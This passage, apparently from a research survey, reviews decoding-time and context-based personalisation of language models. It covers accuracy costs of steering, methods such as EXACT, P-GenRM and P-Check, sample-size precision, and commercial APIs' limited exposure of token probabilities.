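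They also trained an adjustable control for shorter reasoning. At a setting of 0.5, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used 38 per cent fewer tokens on MATH500 and lost only 1.4 points of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest, it lost 8.8 points at the same setting. At 0.75, its accuracy on that contest fell from 51.7 to 11.3 per cent. A user who likes brief answers would lose little accuracy on ordinary problems but a great deal on difficult ones.

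Context-based methods also have drawbacks. *PersonaDual* (2026) reports that including a user's persona in the prompt lowered accuracy on factual questions by up to 8 per cent but improved results on personal ones by about 10 to 20 per cent. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, an irrelevant profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, everyday knowledge and exam questions by up to 4.3 per cent, and some models turned plain factual answers into personal advice. *PrefDisco* (2025) reports that adapting to a user's preferences led to a 12.1 per cent loss on AIME problems but a 5.4 per cent gain on CommonsenseQA. It suggests that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of ways to solve problems, and that asking for a different kind of explanation can disrupt them.

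Florea (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, put a safety instruction and three examples in the prompt, chosen for the kind of offensive language that each PRISM user seemed most sensitive to. The average gap in automatically scored toxicity between the new answers and the user's top-rated answer shrank by 51 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. But with the same kind of prompt, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.6 to 29.7 per cent, the largest loss among these context-based methods and close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen's fell only from 72.4 to 70.4 per cent.

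Llama probably kept its knowledge. The test used the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, and several paragraphs about offensive language may have shifted those probabilities. A practical system could leave out the safety text for unrelated questions. The toxicity result also needs caution, because an answer can match the toxicity of a user's favourite answer without being one the user would like. On Llama, the instruction without any examples reduced the gap by 41 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't come from personalisation.

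Some steering does less harm than this. *Memory Inception* (2026) tests Qwen3-30B-A3B with six styles, such as warm, formal and curt. The unsteered model got 97 per cent of GSM8K problems right. Asking for a style in the prompt lowered this to between 91 and 96 per cent, and the curt style lowered it most. Adjusting the model's internal numbers during generation gave 95.5 to 97.5 per cent. Weak steering may do little harm simply because it changes little. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) accounts for this by plotting the loss of ability against how strongly the intended quality appears in the text, so that researchers can compare methods that produce that quality equally strongly.

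Steering can also improve reasoning if the reward favours correct reasoning. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) had a small model propose text and a reward model help choose among the proposals. On mathematics and science problems, this was more accurate than a similar selection from the small model's output alone. The losses elsewhere therefore come from what the methods reward, not from guided decoding itself. There is less evidence about programming, because although Fei and colleagues included coding requests in their chat test, GPT-4o graded the answers.

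### The task, the measure and the room to differ

The table below brings together typical results for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Usual measure | Typical result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Reward score or win rate | Large gains on the steering reward, less consistent gains with other graders | Graders may reward length and polish |
| Summarising | Held-out human choices | Personal models predict choices only slightly better than general ones | Annotators mostly want the same qualities |
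| Writing in a user's voice | ROUGE | Small gains on headlines and titles, larger ones on abstracts and reviews | The user might like other wording as much |
| Personal advice | Share of the user's points covered | Gains from choosing among samples | Irrelevant extra material costs nothing |
| Following a stated preference | Judge's check for violations | Gains of 7 to 11 points with REAR | Most of the benefit disappears in long conversations |
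| Role-play | Judge's rating out of five | Changes of 0.1 or less | The tests are small, and a language model plays the user |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | Gains from rewarding careful work, losses from steering towards style or brevity | Correctness doesn't depend on taste |
| Knowledge questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | Usually small losses, occasionally a collapse | The prompt may disturb the answer format |
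| Refusing harmful requests | Separate scores for help and harm | Less harm, usually with less help | Graders disagree about the trade-off |

Differences between rows can come from the measure alone. Researchers can check this by grading the same outputs in two ways, as Chittepu and colleagues did. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, steering Qwen3-8B more strongly with ARGS raised the reward, but GPT-4 judged the answers worse unless the researchers capped the reward for each token. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) found that personalised answers matched a single reference answer less closely, though their reasoning improved. The match fell mainly on simple factual questions, where personal details changed the wording but not the core meaning.

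REAR's tree search gained 10.7 points on preferences stated outright and 7.1 on those mentioned in passing, but which gain looks larger depends on how it is reported. As a percentage of the greedy score, the gains are 16 and 59 per cent respectively. As a share of the points still available above that score, they are 32 and 8 per cent.

Results depend on the task even when the measure stays the same. Gan and colleagues scored both GSM8K and TruthfulQA by accuracy, yet the same guide and base model had opposite results on the two. AIME and MATH500 are both mathematics benchmarks scored by the number of correct answers, but shorter reasoning lowered scores far more on AIME, the harder of the two.

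The third cause is how much the possible outputs differ. A model that gets 97 per cent of GSM8K problems right can lose a lot from steering but gain at most three percentage points. Methods that choose among samples need at least one good sample, and Lin and Zhang call this dependence on the base model a fundamental limitation. Short texts leave less to choose from, which may be partly why the small ranker's gains levelled off early on headlines and titles. But a more varied pool can be harder to use, as UserAlign needed about three times as many comparisons for images as for food.

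A final score can't show whether the model produced no good outputs or the method failed to pick them. When users mentioned a preference in passing, greedy decoding scored 12 on PrefEval. If each sample independently had a 12 per cent chance of success, at least one of 16 would succeed 87 per cent of the time, far above the 16.2 that REAR reached with Best-of-16. Either REAR overlooked many good responses or, more likely, the model failed repeatedly on the same prompts. Having the judge grade all 16 samples instead of only the chosen one would show which, but would take 16 times as much grading.

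## Transfer to new users, new preferences and new models

Papers on decoding-time alignment often claim that a method "generalises", which can mean anything from working on a new prompt to working for new users over months. To support such a claim, researchers must keep whatever is supposed to be new out of both training and tuning.

Most tests hold out only some pairs or prompts, but several recent ones go further. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which tests on people not used for training. (*Personalized RewardBench* is a different benchmark.) *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trained on PRISM users and also tested on two other datasets. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) studied preferences that change with the topic. *Hard Rules, Soft Preferences* (2026) reports usage figures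 from a travel app.

| What is new | What researchers must keep out of training and tuning | Closest published design |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a known user | Every pair with a test prompt | LaMP's tests on later texts by known users |
| Topics for a known user | All of the user's choices on the test topics | Yu and colleagues, though they split pairs at random |
| Users | The test users, apart from a few choices for adapting to them | Ryan and colleagues |
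| Preference attributes | The attribute and anything close to it | PAD's tests on attributes such as "expert" and "concise" |
| Base models | The new model, with the learned reward left unchanged | PAD's tests on four other base models |
| Kinds of task | All data from that kind of task | Ma and colleagues, who trained reward models on Chatbot Arena choices and tested them on personal questions |
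| Real use over time | Everything that happens after launch | *Hard Rules, Soft Preferences* |

A method may succeed at a wider claim and still fail at a narrower one. For example, it may work for new users who ask familiar questions but fail when a known user asks about a new subject.

### How EXACT adapts to the topic

Drift applies the same attribute weights to a user's requests on every topic. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because a person's preferred style can reverse between topics. In one example, a user preferred a bare factual summary of a post about wedding invitations but a fuller account of an insurance dispute. Another user wanted numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute study tips.

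These examples are weak evidence of a change in taste, because each side of the contrast comes from a single choice. The user may have rejected the short insurance summary because it left out something important. The paper labels the wedding and insurance examples as PRISM data, but both are Reddit posts and probably come from the summary dataset, whose labellers were told to judge quality.

EXACT uses a list of 42 attributes modelled on Drift's. For each of the user's past choices, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, give the highest value of

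log p(preferred response | prompt, attributes) − log p(rejected response | prompt, attributes)

Suppose that, without any attributes, the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, a difference of −2. Adding "concise" changes these to −37 and −41, a difference of 4. If no other attribute gives a larger difference, EXACT keeps "concise", then finds the best second attribute to add, and then the best third. This takes 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 trials, compared with 11,480 for testing every possible set of three. On the summary data, this shortcut achieved 90 to 97 per cent of the best possible value.

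When the user writes a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and copies its attributes. It adds them to the new prompt as a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic", and the base model then answers as usual. EXACT is therefore a context-based method, and it needs only one model. Finding the attributes took about 5 per cent of the time needed to answer a prompt.

### When pooling topics does harm

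Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against pooling a user's topics. If a method estimates one average from all topics and applies it to a particular topic, its expected squared error is

(overall average − topic's average)² + variance within topics / number of examples

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose a user's liking for concision is +1 for news and −1 for travel, with equal numbers of past choices on each, and individual choices vary around these values with a variance of 1. With 20 choices, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/20 = 1.05 for either topic. Averaging only the ten choices on the relevant topic gives an expected squared error of 1/10 = 0.1. With 2,000 choices, the errors are 1.0005 and 0.001.

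Pooling is better when tastes differ little between topics. If the two values are +0.1 and −0.1, the pooled error with 20 choices is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, which is lower than the 0.1 from estimating each topic separately. With this amount of data, separating the topics helps only if each topic's value is more than about 0.22 from the overall average. Users with few recorded choices may therefore be better off with a single profile, even if their tastes vary somewhat.

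The theorem also doesn't closely match what EXACT does. It shows that a method can identify a prompt's topic from the numbers that represent the prompt, if the topics are far enough apart and each has enough examples. It doesn't prove that prompts on the same topic call for the same style. The method it analyses averages all past prompts on a topic, whereas EXACT copies the attributes from just one. In the example above, an estimate from one choice on the right topic would have an error of 1, hardly better than pooling.

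### EXACT on a small sample of PRISM users

Yu and colleagues drew ten PRISM users at random, with about 20 preference pairs each, and repeated the draw twice. They used four-fifths of each user's pairs for learning and the rest for testing. The table shows the average percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
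| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| A reward model for each user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |

EXACT beat Drift by 5 to 10 points on PRISM. On the summary data, EXACT also led with Llama and Gemma, but with Qwen it scored slightly below the separate reward models (60.3 against 60.8 per cent). Kim and colleagues had reported about 70 per cent for Drift on PRISM, but Drift had 50 examples in their test and only about 16 in this one.

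The random split may have given EXACT an unfair advantage, because one PRISM prompt can produce several pairs. If a user preferred reply A to B and C, the pair A–B may be in the training set and A–C in the test set. EXACT then retrieves the identical prompt, along with attributes chosen partly because they make reply A more likely. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same set would prevent this, and a test of new topics would require keeping all pairs from a topic in the same set.

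Another experiment, on the summary data, compared EXACT with a version that used one attribute set for all of a user's prompts. Retrieval raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.8 points. But the version without retrieval used the attribute set with the highest score in training, and if that score came from a single extreme pair, the set may have represented the user poorly. A fairer comparison would use the three attributes that together best explain all the user's choices.

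The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash read each user's past choices and then compare new summaries. EXACT won 72 to 78 per cent of comparisons against the unsteered model, and Drift won 66 to 69 per cent. This test covered ten users with 15 prompts each.

### How much ten users can show

Pairs from the same person aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a method that misunderstands someone will tend to get many of that person's choices wrong. If each user supplies k pairs and the correlation between results for the same user is ρ, the number of independent pairs that would carry the same information is

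total pairs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 10 users, 20 test pairs each and an assumed within-user correlation of 0.2, the 200 pairs give as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42 independent ones. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 42), or about 7 points. Treating all 200 pairs as independent would give about 3 points.

Collecting more choices from the same people hardly helps. With 40 pairs per user, the total is equivalent to 45 independent pairs, and no number of pairs from these ten users could be equivalent to more than 50. Twenty users with 20 pairs each would provide the equivalent of 83 and reduce the standard error to 5 points. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, but researchers could estimate the actual value from per-user results.

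The EXACT test is less precise because only about four pairs per user were left for testing. Under the same assumption, each draw of ten users is equivalent to 25 independent pairs, which gives a standard error of about 9 points, or about 5 points for all three draws together. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is usually more precise than this, so EXACT's lead over Drift could still be real.

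The published standard deviations are surprisingly small, ranging from 0.15 to 0.98 points across the three draws for EXACT on PRISM. Even if all 40 test pairs in a draw were independent, a spread as small as 0.15 would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 attempts. Either the test sets were much larger than the description implies, or the figures measure something other than variation between groups of users.

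### PersonalRewardBench and unseen users

PersonalRewardBench has a far larger sample. Ryan and colleagues selected 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, and reserved about half of them (89 from Arena and 378 from PRISM) for the final test. If each of the 378 PRISM users supplied ten test pairs, the standard error would be about 1.2 points under the same assumed correlation.

They kept only users with at least five pairs, only requests that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. These filters remove many easy cases, so accuracies on this benchmark are not directly comparable with those on the full datasets.

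*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test a reward model that explains its scores. The model reads three of the user's past choices, writes a description of the user's likely tastes, and turns that description into a weighted list of criteria for the current request. It then scores both responses against the list. The researchers first trained the model on evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct rankings and criteria that matched the user's preferences.

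P-GenRM can also write several lists of criteria and average the scores, and it can add scores based on the past choices of similar users. The table gives accuracies for models of eight billion parameters.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 lists for the user and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
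| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding similar users' preferences to the user's own helped a little, but used alone they did worse than an ordinary reward model with no information about the individual. On PRISM, even the full version was only about five points better than that ordinary model.

P-GenRM also needs a minimum number of choices from each new user. On Arena, versions that learned from one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8, 64.6, 72.7 and 72.5 per cent. The versions with one or two choices were less accurate than the ordinary reward model, so a service could start new users on the ordinary model and switch to P-GenRM after recording three choices.

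Success also varied between groups of users. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues grouped PRISM users by inferred preferences, accuracy ranged from 58 per cent in the worst group to 75 per cent in the best.

### P-GenRM on a new dataset

The researchers also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, which they had not used to train it. Six language models answered the questions, and three graders scored each answer against the asker's list of points. The researchers ranked the six models by total score in each subject area, then checked how closely each reward model reproduced those rankings.

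P-GenRM had an average rank correlation of 0.638 across three subjects, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a general model nearly thirty times its size. This is the smallest lead possible, though the paper presents it as strong generalisation. With six models to rank, the correlation in each subject can change only in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057. P-GenRM was one step behind Qwen3-235B on arts questions and one step ahead in each of the other two subjects.

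Ranking models by their totals is also a weak test of whether a reward model captures individual taste, since it could do well just by recognising which model generally writes the best answers. Two of the three graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the six models whose answers they graded.

P-GenRM provides more evidence about scorers than about decoding, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model rather than to steer a frozen one. P-GenRM writes out an analysis before each score, so it would be impractical for token-by-token guidance, but it could rank complete responses in Best-of-N.

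### P-Check on other people's data

P-Check also produces criteria for each request. A small model with three billion parameters reads a summary of the user's preferences and writes a checklist, marking each item as essential, important or optional. A language-model judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on every item, and P-Check adds up the scores, weighting essential items by 1, important ones by 0.7 and optional ones by 0.3. A response that scores 8 on an essential item and 5 on an optional one gets a total of 8 + 1.5 = 9.5.

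To teach the model which items matter, Seo and Lee generated answers for users with very different tastes and compared them with the response the target user had chosen. An item received more weight if removing it made the chosen response harder to distinguish from the others. This weighting is meant to favor criteria specific to the user over signs of general quality.

P-Check and the trained baselines learned only from PRISM users and were then tested on new users from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE, a benchmark for personalised answers based on web searches. The table shows accuracies with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

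| Scorer | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.2% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Reward model with a written persona | 62.7% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama as judge | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama as judge, with P-Check | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

The trained reward models fell towards chance on the unfamiliar datasets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had tested the same type of reward model with a written persona, but trained it on data from both Arena and PRISM. It scored 62.8 per cent on PRISM, almost exactly the same as in the P-Check test, and 69.8 per cent on Arena, 13 points higher than in that test. The two experiments may differ in other details, but the matching PRISM results suggest that the lack of Arena training data caused most of the difference on Arena. Moving to a new dataset can evidently lower scores far more than moving to new users within a familiar one.

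P-Check held up better, though its lead on Arena is uncertain. The best rival there, a judge with a written persona, scored 58.8 per cent, and its 95 per cent interval overlaps P-Check's. The BESPOKE result is much stronger, but P-Check did better on BESPOKE than on the dataset it was trained for, so BESPOKE's preference pairs must suit it in some way. Those pairs come from people's average scores on several aspects of personalisation, and P-Check also scores responses by adding up separate criteria.

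Seo and Lee did test P-Check in decoding. On BESPOKE, they sampled ten responses to each question and kept the one P-Check scored highest. The benchmark's quality score rose from 51.6 to 59.8 with Llama-3-8B and from 51.7 to 57.3 with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. The best rival scorer reached about 55 with both models. These gains show that the checklist can improve new text on an unfamiliar dataset, though the people whose preferences it represented didn't judge the results.

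### Whether larger models change the picture

Most tests of decoding-time alignment use open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, although Nudging and UserAlign are exceptions. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, since in tests by Rezk and colleagues, in-context learning overtook reward guidance as the base model grew.

Testing a method on several base models doesn't always test transfer between them. Yu and colleagues repeated the entire EXACT procedure for each of their three models, which shows that the procedure works on all three. They could have tested transfer by finding a user's attributes with one model and using them with another model.

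Using larger models as scorers has improved accuracy unevenly. Increasing P-GenRM from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its accuracy by less than one point on either Arena or PRISM. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as P-Check's judge raised accuracy by 8 points on Arena and 2 on BESPOKE, but made no real difference on PRISM. OpenAI's o3 predicted only 56.3 per cent of PRISM choices with a basic prompt, and 63.9 per cent when Zhang, Lin and colleagues told it to first infer a persona and scoring criteria.

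The limit on PRISM therefore seems to come partly from the data, since a few past choices between short replies may not contain enough information for even a very capable model to predict the next choice. But these scorers date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o-mini is far behind the commercial models of late 2026. A stronger base model might follow a short description of the user so well that extra steering adds nothing, or it might produce a wider range of good responses for a scorer to choose from.

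### Which commercial models expose token probabilities

Guided decoding is hard to test on the strongest models because their makers often don't reveal token probabilities. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

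Access to token probabilities can also be unreliable. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but that requests for two or more of the most likely tokens at each position caused server errors on several of these models. Guided decoding needs those alternatives because it can't promote a token that the API doesn't return.

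J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

Even where a service returns probabilities, steering would be slow. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is enough for methods such as ARGS and PAD that consider ten. But the developer's software would have to pick each token and send the text back before the model could continue, so a 200-token answer could require 200 requests.

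EXACT and REAR have a different problem, because they need the probability of an existing response under a changed prompt, which log-probabilities for newly generated text don't provide. A developer could find a user's EXACT attributes with an open model and then put them in a commercial model's prompt, but attributes that suit one model may not suit the other.

Even Best-of-N, which needs no token probabilities, is slightly restricted. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests that have reasoning switched on, so they can't use it to make the samples more varied.

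### Real use over time

Evidence from real use is scarcer still. *Hard Rules, Soft Preferences* describes FlyEnJoy, a travel app that replaced fixed packing lists with personalised ones. The app combines rules about what a trip requires with learned preferences, so it isn't a decoding-time method. After the change, users started three times as many checklists and completed twice as many. They also spent less time per session and made fewer manual edits.

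Users made fewer edits, which suggests that the new lists suited them better. However, if starts tripled and completions only doubled, the share of started checklists that users completed fell by a third. The app's interface stayed the same, so a redesign can't explain the increase, but the study compares usage before and after launch without a control group. A holiday season or an influx of new users could have produced some of it.

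A decoding-time method would need a stricter trial. Researchers could randomly assign users to steered or unsteered answers, follow them for several months, and occasionally ask them to choose between the two without knowing which was which. The trial would also show whether old preferences eventually make answers worse. EXACT adds each new choice to its memory but has no rule for discarding outdated ones, so a preference from a year ago can still determine today's answer if the prompts are similar. Ryan and colleagues call for data from users who return over a long period, which researchers could use to measure how quickly preferences go out of date.
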